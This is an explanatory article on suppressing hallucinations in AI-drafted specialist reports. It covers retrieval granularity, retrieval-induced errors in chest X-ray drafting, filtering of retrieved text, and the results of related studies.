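# Suppressing hallucinations in specialist reports with retrieval and consistency checks

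## What a faithful report is and how a grounded pipeline produces one

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the text before it. Engineers, doctors, lawyers and consultants now use these models to draft specialist reports, which set out findings about a particular structure, patient, case or market based on specific records. Some of what the models write has no basis in those records, and such statements are commonly called hallucinations. The common defence is a grounded pipeline, which finds the relevant source text, gives it to the model before it writes, and then checks the draft.

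### Faithfulness, truth and the kinds of error

Language researchers first used the word "hallucination" in work on automatic summarisation, where it meant content unfaithful to the input document (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*). Its meaning has since drifted. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve it for answers that are wrong and show no doubt. The older sense is more useful for someone checking a report, because the checker has the documents and seldom has another way to establish what is true.

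The source set is the documents and data that a report may rely on. A claim is the smallest statement in the report that a reader can check on its own. A hallucination is a claim that is either contradicted, meaning that it conflicts with the source set, or unsupported, meaning that the source set contains nothing on the matter. An unsupported claim is a hallucination even if it is true. An omission is something that the report should have taken from the source set but did not.

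Suppose a model drafts an inspection report on a road bridge. The inspection record lists section loss in the steel at pier 2 (the share of the steel's cross-section that corrosion has removed) as 12 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2024. The draft gives it as 12 mm, up from 8 mm. The sentence reads well, and its numbers and trend are right, but the unit is wrong. On a 20 mm plate that had thinned evenly, 12 per cent would be 2.4 mm, while 12 mm would be most of the plate, so the claim is contradicted. If the draft had added that road salt caused the corrosion, and no document mentioned a cause, that claim would be unsupported, though it might well be correct. If the draft had left out the rise since 2024, that would be an omission. Before drafting began, the engineer in charge also settled three facts, which form a fixed-fact sheet: construction in 1974, three spans and a 40-tonne weight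 limit. None of them concerns corrosion.

A report is faithful if it agrees with its sources, and true if it agrees with the world. If a bridge inspector wrote 12 per cent where the measurement was 21, a faithful report repeats the mistake. An experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how far faithfulness and truth can differ. The model was told to answer only from the supplied text. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 attempts, although it had answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly with no passages and, necessarily, a different instruction. Declining is what a report writer wants when the sources lack an answer. But by following the supplied text, the model also repeated corrupted evidence in its answers. A grounded pipeline is therefore only as accurate as its sources, whose accuracy someone has to check separately.

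### Why models write what their sources do not contain

False statements in a model's output need not come from false statements in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They compare writing with an easier task: sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, where half are valid and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can do the sorting, since it assigns every statement a probability, and one can count as valid whatever lies above a threshold. The two error rates then obey

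writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Both corrections are small for a fact like a birthday, with one right date against 364 wrong ones. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so sorting is easy and writing goes well. Birthdays follow none. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

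Like birthdays, the findings of a specialist report are mostly individual facts that a model can't work out from general patterns, as it can with grammar. The section loss at a particular bridge pier appears in a single inspection record, which may not have been in the training text. That text does contain many sentences of the form "section loss has increased from this to that", so the model can learn to write such a sentence but has almost nothing from which to learn the correct number.

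Later training reduces such errors, but the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered almost everything, got more than three quarters wrong, and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 75 per cent for three.

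Guessing remains common in the leading models of late 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The test asks short factual questions from fields that include law, health and engineering. Models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if confident and otherwise to abstain. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among only the questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, or i/(p + i + a), where i counts incorrect answers, p partly correct ones and a abstentions. The current version has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

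In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort. These rates apply only to the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of questions correctly, so its 11 per cent applies to the other 42 per cent, which makes about five wrong answers per hundred questions. Because the test supplies no sources, it shows the risk of writing from memory (whatever training has stored in the model's parameters), not how accurately the same models report a document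 in the prompt.

Putting the document in the prompt helps, but the model can still get it wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1 and the word was in the question. Stored associations can also displace supplied text. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) traced this to the deeper layers of the network, where certain components overwrote information from the prompt with memorised content. A model may also follow misleading text when its memory was right, as *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) notes. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes answers that are correct but not supported by the supplied evidence, which a reader checking only for truth would accept.

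### Why a report is harder than an answer

A single answer may contain one claim, but a report can contain hundreds. If each claim has a 1 per cent chance of being a hallucination and errors are independent, a report of 100 claims has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of containing at least one. Reducing that chance to below 10 per cent requires a rate of roughly one hallucination per thousand claims. Errors in real drafts probably cluster, so some reports would have many and others few. Even then, the claim-level rate (the share of claims that are hallucinations) can be low while the report-level rate (the share of reports with at least one) is high.

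Reports must also be complete. In *LANCER*, Ju, Landry and colleagues (2026) used a collection of some ten million documents and 19 report requests, each with a list of facts that a good report should contain, averaging about 22 per request. The top ten documents from a keyword search covered 64 per cent of those facts, and the best method that did not use the official list covered 77 per cent. A model given only the keyword search's ten documents has to omit the missing facts or supply them from memory.

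A report also combines facts from its sources. "Section loss has risen by half since 2024" is a fair statement about the invented bridge, but it is calculated from two measurements, and a passage that only lists those measurements will not contain it. Figures also have units, dates and baselines, any of which can change while the digits stay the same. Citing a work implies that it exists and supports the sentence, but published reports have cited works that do not exist.

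### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant source text and giving it to the model before it writes. Li and colleagues say it lets operators update a system's knowledge without retraining the model and makes answers easier to trace. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys its many variants.

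Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the documents into passages, often called chunks. The simplest method gives every chunk the same number of tokens (words or fragments of words), with some overlap between neighbours. This is fast and predictable, but it sometimes splits an idea between two chunks.

When a request arrives, the system scores the passages against it. Keyword search looks for the same words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word w in the query:

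score = Σ IDF(w) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length/average length))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the passage, and IDF(w) is larger for words that are rare in the collection. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition raises the score, and b controls the correction for long passages. Ju and colleagues set them to 1.2 and 0.75 for their larger collection. BM25 takes little compute and works well for serial numbers, proper names and other rare strings. It handles paraphrase poorly, so a query for "section loss" gives no score to a passage about a flange that "corrosion has thinned".

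Embedding search can match a query to passages that express the same idea in different words. A neural network converts the query and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each passage is scored by the inner product of its vector and the query's. In Ju and colleagues' tests, the top ten documents from an embedding model covered 70 per cent of the required facts on one collection and 67 per cent on another, compared with 64 and 54 per cent for BM25. Because the network processes the query and passage separately, it can miss fine distinctions.

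Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. One common rule scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A passage ranked third on both lists scores 0.0317, which beats the 0.0307 of a passage ranked first on one list and tenth on the other. A second model may then compare the best candidates more closely with the query and reorder them. The designer chooses a number k, and the system places the top k passages in the prompt with the request and an instruction to rely on them. In newer, "agentic" systems, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

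### The stages of a grounded pipeline

RAG reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Li and colleagues treat mitigation as the realistic goal, and commercial legal research systems that use retrieval still hallucinate. It also matters where an error arose, and Tang and colleagues point out that scoring only the final answer cannot distinguish evidence the search missed from evidence the model failed to use. The invented bridge draft kept the figures 12 and 8, so the inspection record evidently reached the model and the unit went wrong afterwards, which better search would not have prevented. A full pipeline therefore has several stages, each aimed at a different error.

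| Stage | What happens | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sizing the passages | The designer sets the retrieval granularity: the size of the retrieved unit, from a whole document down to a single statement | Omissions, and findings cut off from their units, dates or conditions |
| 2. Screening the retrieved text | The system removes or marks irrelevant, outdated or false passages | Retrieval-induced hallucinations: false findings that the model copies from retrieved text |
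| 3. Traceable drafting | The model ties each claim to a passage as it writes | Claims with no identifiable source |
| 4. Fixed-fact test | A filter prompt has a model compare the draft with the fixed-fact sheet and accept or reject it | Conflicts with settled facts, such as a wrong year of construction |
| 5. Claim check | A verifier (a model or program) tests whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it; this is an entailment check | Contradicted and unsupported claims |
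| 6. Repetition check | The system runs the same task several times and keeps what the runs agree on | Errors that vary from run to run |
| 7. Measurement | People count the real errors that the checks let through (the miss rate) and the correct claims that they flag (the false-alarm rate) | Misplaced trust in the checks |
| 8. Repair and release | The system or an editor corrects or deletes flagged claims, and someone decides whether the report goes out | New errors from the repairs, and release of a report with serious errors left in it |

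A claim check can't catch omissions, because it tests only the sentences in the draft. To find what is missing, the checker also needs a list of what the report should contain. Lists of this kind came with Ju and colleagues' 19 requests, but for most specialist reports somebody has to write one.

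## Choosing how much source text to retrieve at a time

The first decision in a grounded pipeline is the retrieval granularity, which is how much text to store and return as one unit. Li and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which large units bring context but also noise, while small units are more precise but take more processing. In a specialist report, each size also tends to produce its own kind of error.

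### What each size keeps and loses

| Unit | What it keeps | What it loses | Error that tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Definitions, conditions and context | Focus, since most of the text is beside the point | Findings about the wrong component, patient or year |
| Section | Its heading and most nearby qualifiers | Definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document | A rule without its exception |
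| Fixed-length passage | A predictable amount of neighbouring text | Whatever lies beyond the cut | Half-sentences that the model joins or completes wrongly |
| Sentence | One complete thought in its original wording | What "it" or "the same pier" refers to | A correct finding attached to the wrong thing |
| Single statement or key phrase | One finding, free of its neighbours | Hedges, dates and comparisons that the extraction step dropped | A lost qualifier, or an omission |
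| Table row or graph relation | The link between an item and its value | Column headings, units and footnotes | A correct number with the wrong unit or date |

Retrieving whole documents leaves nothing out, but a model may use a long text less well than a short one. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that answers got worse once the retrieved text exceeded about 2,500 tokens. The test used general-knowledge questions and a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the threshold may well be higher for a leading model. Up to about 5,000 tokens, splitting text at the ends of sentences worked as well as semantic chunking, which splits it where the topic changes. Sentence splitting was also the most cost-effective method. Overlap between neighbouring passages brought no measurable benefit and made indexing more expensive.

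Cutting text by length alone can split sentences, and a model may then join fragments that don't belong together. *CHATREPORT* (Ni, Bingler and colleagues, 2023), an early report-analysis system, used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer questions about companies' sustainability reports. It split each report into passages of 500 characters with 20 characters of overlap, the setting at which its search worked best, and usually retrieved the top 20. In one case, passage 174 broke off in a sentence about extra costs that the insurer Assurant might face, "associated with tracking". Passage 186, which came next in the prompt but not in the report, began with "climate hazards", the end of a different sentence. The answer joined the two and listed the cost of "tracking climate hazards" among the company's risks.

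Ni and colleagues had told the model that passages might start or stop mid-sentence, but it still joined them. Annotators checked 110 answers from each model and found that the source report fully supported 83.6 per cent of ChatGPT's and 69.1 per cent of GPT-4's. Most of the unsupported content came from extrapolating beyond the passages. Both models are now old, and a current one may make this mistake less often. Still, the passage size that suited the search was evidently not safe for writing answers.

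### The bridge record at three sizes

Suppose the invented inspection record runs to 40 pages. One page has a table headed "Section loss, per cent of original cross-section", with one row for each pier. The row for pier 2 reads "Pier 2: 12 (2024: 8)". Below the table, a paragraph lists the thicknesses of steel plates in millimetres.

If the system retrieves the whole record, the model receives the heading and the row together, and "per cent" stays close to "12". The model also receives the figures for every other pier and 39 pages on drainage, bearings and parapets. It is fairly unlikely to get the unit wrong. It is more likely to give a figure from the wrong pier, or to give no figure because it missed the row.

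With fixed-length passages, the cut may fall between the rows for pier 1 and pier 2. The heading, with the unit "per cent", then ends up in one passage, and the next begins "Pier 2: 12 (2024: 8)" and continues with the plate thicknesses. A search for corrosion at pier 2 could easily rank the second passage first, since it includes "Pier 2". The model then receives two numbers without a unit, followed by thicknesses in millimetres, and writes "12 mm, up from 8 mm", which would account for the faulty draft. An overlap of 20 characters would not reach back to the heading.

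When a system retrieves single table rows, the result depends on how it builds its index. If it stores only the text of each row, every row loses its unit of measurement, not just those that a cut separates from the heading. If it copies the heading into each row, the stored text becomes "Section loss, per cent of original cross-section. Pier 2: 12 (2024: 8)", and later cuts can't separate the number from its unit. The row may still lack a footnote, such as one stating that the inspector could not reach the north face.

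Copying headings is a simple case of contextual retrieval, which *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes as adding document-level context to each passage before indexing it for both embedding and keyword search. For the bridge, the heading also has to go into the prompt, because the model that writes the sentence can't use a heading that only helped the search engine find the row.

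### Searching small units and returning larger ones

The best passage size for finding a fact may differ from the best size for reading it, so many systems search small units and return the larger unit around each hit. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) calls this small-to-big retrieval. Its version searches pieces half the normal passage length, then gives the model the full-length passage containing the best match. An alternative in the same paper, the sliding window, makes each passage overlap the next by a quarter of its length. For the bridge, a small-to-big system would match the row for pier 2 and return the whole table with its heading.

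Other systems keep several sizes in one index. Li and colleagues cite MoG and KET-RAG, which organise the sources at several levels so that the system can pick one to suit the task. *MG²-RAG* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) links the levels in a graph that connects passages, images and the people, places or things they mention. A match with a sentence raises the score of the entities in it, and the score then spreads along the links. The system returns the passages with the highest totals, which the model reads as ordinary text. Dai and colleagues tested it on tasks involving images, so its value for text-heavy reports is uncertain.

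### Weighing sizes for each query: UMG-RAG

A fixed rule such as small-to-big treats every query the same way. But a query for a serial number may need keyword search over short units, while a loosely worded question may need embedding search over long ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Retrieval for Long-Document RAG* (Jung and Wang, 2026) presents UMG-RAG, a four-step method that adjusts the balance between search types and unit lengths for each query without training any model.

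1. The system splits every document into overlapping units of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 sentences. It searches each size twice, once with embeddings and once with SPLADEv3, a neural relative of keyword search. That makes ten searches, and each keeps its best 100 units.
2. Scores from different searches have different scales. Within each list, the system subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to get a standardised score z for each unit. It then turns these into shares that add up to one: p(u) = exp(z(u)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over all units v in the list.
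3. It measures how evenly each list spreads its shares with the normalised entropy H = −Σ p log p / log n, where n is the number of units in the list. H is 1 if all shares are equal and close to 0 if one unit takes almost everything. The confidence of the list is 1 − H, and its weight w is that confidence divided by the total for all ten lists.
4. Each unit gets a combined score P(u), the sum of w × p(u) over the lists that contain it. The system divides P(u) by the square root of the unit's length, which mildly favours short units, and places the top five in the prompt.

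Two lists of four units, one with raw scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 4, 3, 2 and 1, show the effect of the third step. In the first list, the top unit gets a share of 77 per cent, H is 0.57 and the confidence is 0.43. In the second, the top unit's share is 61 per cent and the confidence is only 0.27. If these were the only two lists, the first would get 61 per cent of the weight.

The confidence depends only on the relative spacing of the scores. Scores of 4.03, 4.02, 4.01 and 4.00 would get the same 0.27 as 4, 3, 2 and 1, because standardising removes the difference in spread. A search that strongly favours one pier also gets a high weight even if that pier is the wrong one.

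Jung and Wang add a second version, UMGP-RAG, which also returns larger units by replacing each hit of two or four sentences with the eight-sentence unit around it, its "parent". If several hits share a parent, their scores combine as 1 − Π(1 − P(u)), so a parent with more supporting hits ranks higher. The system skips any unit whose overlap with one it has already chosen makes up at least 75 per cent of the shorter of the two. The paper's main text divides the parent's score by the square root of its length, but the algorithm in the appendix does not, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose between them.

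They tested both versions on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, Natural Questions and HotPotQA. HotPotQA's questions require facts from more than one place. They combined three embedding models with two writing models of about 3 billion parameters each. The figures below are for Natural Questions, with BGE-M3 as the embedding model and Qwen2.5-3B as the writing model. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match.

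| Method | Answer appears in the top five units | F1 of the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, one size | 85.6% | 0.441 |
| LongRAG (larger units) | 91.0% | 0.460 |
| Both searches, merged by rank | 82.4% | 0.493 |
| UMG-RAG | 80.2% | 0.481 |
| UMGP-RAG | 87.6% | 0.505 |

LongRAG retrieved the answer most often, but the model wrote better answers from shorter text, so choosing a method by its retrieval results alone would have led to worse answers.

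The entropy weighting did little. UMG-RAG had a higher F1 than plain merging by rank in six of the twelve combinations of question set, embedding model and writing model, and a lower one in the other six. UMGP-RAG beat plain merging in all twelve, by 1 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. The gain therefore seems to come from returning the parent and removing duplicates. Plain merging with the same additions might do as well, but Jung and Wang did not test it. With the strongest embedding model on HotPotQA, plain embedding search did slightly better than UMGP-RAG when paired with a technique that helps the writing model use long prompts.

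The extra searches also take time. In Jung and Wang's tests, retrieval took 5.36 seconds per question for UMGP-RAG, 1.59 for plain merging and 0.15 for a single embedding search, while the shorter prompts cut generation time by less than half a second. Five seconds hardly matters for a report an engineer will spend an hour reviewing. Even so, the case for the weighting is weak, but there is a fairly good case for searching small passages and returning larger ones, at least for short answers from small models.

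### Radiology: retrieving findings instead of whole reports

Some systems draft a chest X-ray report by finding similar past X-rays and giving the model their reports. A whole report covers the heart, both lungs, the bones and any tubes or devices. If only the heart looks alike in the two images, the model may still copy what the old report says about the other patient's lungs.

*RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reduced the unit of retrieval to a key phrase. The researchers ran RadGraph, a program that extracts findings and the relations between them, over past reports. A language model then turned RadGraph's output into about 243,000 distinct short phrases, leaving out comparisons with earlier examinations. For a new image, a trained network predicts which findings are present, the system retrieves the nearest stored phrase for each, and GPT-4o writes a report from the retrieved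 phrases.

The comparison system stored sentences instead of key phrases, and 73 per cent of its reports contained the word "unchanged", although the model had only one image and nothing to compare it with. With key phrases, the figure was 0.03 per cent, or one report in 3,858. Much of this drop must come from the instruction to leave comparisons out rather than from the smaller unit.

The scores for actual findings moved much less. They were measured with CheXbert, a program that labels reports for 14 observations. Average precision, the share of conditions in the draft that the radiologist's report also contains, stayed at 0.49. Recall, the share of the radiologist's conditions that the draft included, rose from 0.56 to 0.60. RadGraph's more detailed comparison showed small gains in both precision and recall. Park and colleagues also found that most retrieval errors passed into the finished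 report, and they had no radiologists assess the results.

An extraction step has to match what the report's readers need. Leaving out comparisons makes sense when there is a single image, but in the bridge report the same rule would delete "up from 8 per cent in 2024", one of the main findings.

*AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) retrieves both short phrases and a complete report. A detector first draws a box around each suspected abnormality. For each box, the system retrieves the three closest descriptions from a phrase bank, matching on the region's appearance and, where possible, the type of abnormality. It also retrieves one complete past report as a template for structure and style. A fine-tuned language model receives all of this together with the image.

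Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time. With the detector and the template, the system scored 0.548 on the 14 CheXbert labels and 0.145 on RadGraph's measure of detail. Adding phrases made the descriptions more specific, raising the detail score to 0.221, but made the list of conditions slightly less accurate, lowering the label score to 0.526, perhaps because the retrieved wording influenced the model. A further step recovered the loss by adding any condition shared by more than 60 per cent of the ten most similar past cases. It contributed a net 1,087 correct findings and 625 false ones, which were hallucinations caused by retrieval. The final scores of 0.630 for labels and 0.352 for detail came only after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model and let it see the image directly, so they are weak evidence of how the size of the retrieved text affects the results.

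### Whether better retrieval makes a more complete report

Better retrieval should reduce omissions. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Relevance* with 15 search set-ups and four ways of writing a report, using the same 19 report requests as Ju and colleagues. They scored each report by the share of required facts that it included with a suitable citation.

For individual requests, the completeness of the report correlated moderately (0.26 to 0.56) with a search score that rewards new facts and discounts repeated ones. It had almost no correlation (−0.02 to 0.14) with a conventional relevance score, which can rate twenty documents highly even if they all contain the same five facts.

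How much a better search helped depended on the writing method. In the simplest pipeline, which searched once and then wrote, the average coverage of the search and of the reports had a correlation of 0.81. Replacing basic keyword search with a merged and reranked search raised the share of required facts in the report from 45 to 61 per cent. The same change raised the share only from 57 to 60 per cent in a pipeline that wrote ten queries, since the extra queries had already made up for much of the keyword search's weakness. In a pipeline that searched repeatedly to fill gaps, the correlation was 0.29, which could easily be chance with only 15 set-ups.

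Ju and colleagues found a similar link across 18 search pipelines, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.70 between two measures of search coverage and the coverage of the report. They also found that ranking by relevance can reduce completeness. In one case, reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten from 82 to 90 per cent, while coverage of the required facts fell from 73.7 to 72.1 per cent. Their method, LANCER, has a model write sub-questions for the report, rates each document from 0 to 5 on how well it answers each one, and ranks the documents by total score.

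Even so, a large improvement in search improved the reports only slightly. When Ju and colleagues gave LANCER the official list of required facts as its sub-questions, the finished reports' coverage was 1.3 to 4 percentage points higher than with other reranking methods. Some of what the search found was evidently left out of the reports.

The link between better search and higher coverage may disappear on familiar subjects. Samuel and colleagues also had a model write articles about major news events from retrieved videos, and better search went with higher accuracy but slightly lower coverage. They suggest that the model already knew the events and wrote partly from memory. A model could rely on memory much less when writing about a bridge inspection record. Neither study varied the size of the retrieved unit, so they support measuring coverage when choosing a size but do not show which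 size is best.

### Choosing a size and testing it

The choice can start from how much context a single finding needs to be correct. A measurement in an inspection report needs its component, unit and date, so the system should search table rows that include their headings and return the surrounding section. A legal rule needs its definitions and exceptions, so a search over sentences can locate the rule, but the model should read the whole section and the definitions it relies on. A result in a literature review needs its method and sample, which usually means returning at least a paragraph. Key phrases suit reports made up of many separate findings, if the extraction step keeps dates, hedges and any comparison the reader will want.

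The passage size then needs to be tested on the actual documents. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compares 36 ways of splitting text across six subject areas and five embedding models. It cites earlier evidence that passage size has a strong and often uneven effect, and that different embedding models work best with different sizes. A size taken from another project may therefore fail, and changing the embedding model is a reason to repeat the test.

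*The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance* (2026) compares ways of splitting the text by running the same 100 varied questions, written by ChatGPT, against each one. Each question scores one divided by the rank of the first passage that contains the answer, so first place scores 1 and fourth scores 0.25. A language model judges whether a passage contains the answer, and each method's overall score is the average across all questions.

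The design needs changes for reports because its score stops at the first useful passage, while a report may need twenty facts from twenty places. The tester should list the facts required for a few real reports and count how many the search returns. Each method should get the same total amount of text, such as 2,500 tokens, because a longer passage is more likely to contain any given fact by chance. The tester should also have the model write the reports and count how many of those facts they contain, since LongRAG's high search score did not lead to the best answers.

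Finally, a fact should count as found only if the retrieved passage includes everything needed to interpret it. For the invented bridge, that means the pier, the figure, the unit and the year. A passage that begins "Pier 2: 12 (2024: 8)" would pass a test that looked only for the number 12, but would fail this one because it lacks the unit and the year for that number.

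## Keeping retrieved text from adding errors

A retrieved passage can be complete, with its unit and date, and still describe a different bridge from the one in the report. If the model copies a finding that is false for the reported bridge, the error is a retrieval-induced hallucination. Better search may not prevent this, because many systems deliberately retrieve similar cases.

### Evidence about the subject and examples from similar cases

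Retrieved text can support a claim if it is about the subject of the report, such as this bridge's inspection record, this patient's earlier scans or this client's contract. Text about similar cases, such as past reports on bridges of the same design, can show the model how engineers word a finding and which components they usually cover, but it can't show that the finding is true of this bridge. If another bridge has lost 15 per cent of its steel at pier 2, that figure is not evidence about pier 2 of the bridge being inspected.

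A citation to retrieved text can make a finding look better supported than it is. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that drafts the impression, or short conclusion, of a chest X-ray report. The system retrieves similar past cases, gives their impressions to the model as evidence, and requires a marker such as "[Case 1]" for each case used. One draft reports mild atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) at both lung bases and cites Cases 1 and 2. Those citations lead only to other patients' reports, but support for the finding would have to come from the new patient's own image or records.

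The system's citation coverage of 0.867 is the share of expected case markers that appear in the draft, so a false sentence with a marker counts as much as a true one. The system writes no report if the best match falls below a similarity threshold. This check blocked a report on a photograph that was not a chest X-ray, but it blocked none on the X-rays in the evaluation. No radiologist reviewed the drafts.

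A simple precaution is to label every document in the index as either evidence or an example, and to accept citations only to evidence. The model can still copy an example without citing it.

### What similar patients' reports did to X-ray drafts

In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured this copying on 100 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, wrote a report for each study under three conditions: with the image alone, with the image and the reports of the three most similar X-rays in a pool of 400, and with the image and three reports chosen to conflict with the radiologist's findings. The pool contained no other studies of the same patients.

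CheXbert labelled the conditions in every report. The researchers counted a finding as retrieval-induced if it appeared in the draft and in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's report. Clinical F1 combines precision and recall on the CheXbert labels.

| | Image only | Similar reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Drafts with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
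| Drafts with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |

The zero in the first column is true by definition, since the model had no retrieved reports to copy. The second column is more troubling because three quarters of the drafts gained a false finding. Clinical F1 still doubled, partly because in 55 of the 100 studies the retrieved reports led the model to a correct finding it had missed with the image alone. A developer who looked only at F1 would therefore have called retrieval a success.

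Some overlap could be coincidence, because three full reports mention many common conditions. To estimate how much, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only drafts with the reports the model would otherwise have received. The overlap rate was 0.18, about a quarter of the 0.76 observed with similar reports. But the chance rate may be higher for fuller drafts, because the image-only drafts missed most findings and so had fewer chances to overlap by accident.

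The overlap in wording is harder to explain by chance. Of the drafts written with similar reports, 95 per cent contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. All the drafts written with mismatched reports contained such a run, and none of the image-only drafts did. The median longest run was 17 words, and one reached 70. The copied text described other patients' findings, including the position of a catheter, a goitre seen on an earlier scan and a missing breast.

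For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no abnormality, the search wrongly retrieved at least one report describing an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the image embeddings, which reflect anatomy and the way the X-ray was taken more than whether disease is present. Similarly, photographs of two bridges of the same design would look alike whether or not the steel had thinned.

### Filtering by similarity and by agreement on findings

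Discarding retrieved reports that were not similar enough would not have worked here, because no similarity threshold would have separated safe reports from harmful ones. The best match for every X-ray had a similarity between 0.860 and 0.979. The average was 0.944 where retrieval caused a hallucination and 0.941 where it did not. When the researchers divided the studies into four groups from least to most similar, the hallucination rates were 80, 80, 60 and 84 per cent.

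They then simulated a filter based on agreement about findings. Agreement is the number of conditions that the retrieved report and the new X-ray share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the X-ray shows oedema and an effusion, and the report lists oedema and a fracture, they share one of three conditions, so the agreement is 0.33. A threshold of 0.2 keeps that report, and a threshold of 0.4 drops it.

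| Filter | Reports kept, on average | Unsupported findings in them, per study | Radiologist's findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| Agreement of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| Agreement of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |
| Only reports with no extra finding | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the filter removed 61 per cent of the unsupported findings without reducing coverage. It works best on normal X-rays. A normal X-ray shares no condition with an abnormal report, so their agreement is zero however similar the images look. The filter therefore rejected every abnormal report for all 28 normal X-rays.

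These figures describe an ideal filter, because it took the true findings from the radiologist's report. That report does not exist when a system drafts a new one. Removing text that disagrees with those findings is bound to reduce disagreement, so the unchanged coverage is the more informative result. When the researchers took the findings from the model's own image-only draft instead, coverage fell to 16 per cent. They conclude that the filter needs a dedicated X-ray classifier. They did not generate new reports from the filtered text, so its effect on finished drafts is unknown.

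The 76 per cent is a poor estimate for a current radiology system. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model without radiology training, and the 100 studies came from only 27 patients. The pool of 400 was small, and a larger one would probably contain closer matches. Still, Zhang and colleagues' specialised system also picked up false findings from similar cases, so the problem is not limited to weak models.

### RG-MVR at a second hospital

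*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RG-MVR, a system designed to limit the influence of retrieved reports. One part weakens retrieved content that the image does not seem to support. Another sets how much weight to give the image, a summary of stored reports and the closest matches in each case. A third predicts whether the report should mention each condition and, if so, whether it is present, absent or uncertain.

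On MIMIC-CXR, adding the retrieval part alone raised clinical F1 from 0.460 to 0.477 but also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5 to 46.0 per cent, so a gate on the retrieved text was evidently not enough by itself. With all three parts, F1 reached 0.483 and the hallucination rate fell to 39.1 per cent.

Fan and colleagues then tried the system on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. Its clinical F1 fell to 0.071, compared with 0.099 for the baseline and 0.049 for RG-MVR without retrieval. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. When they supplied the correct diagnoses, F1 rose to 0.462, which suggests that much of the failure came from misreading the images. A filter that relied on the system's predicted diagnoses would also fail when they were wrong.

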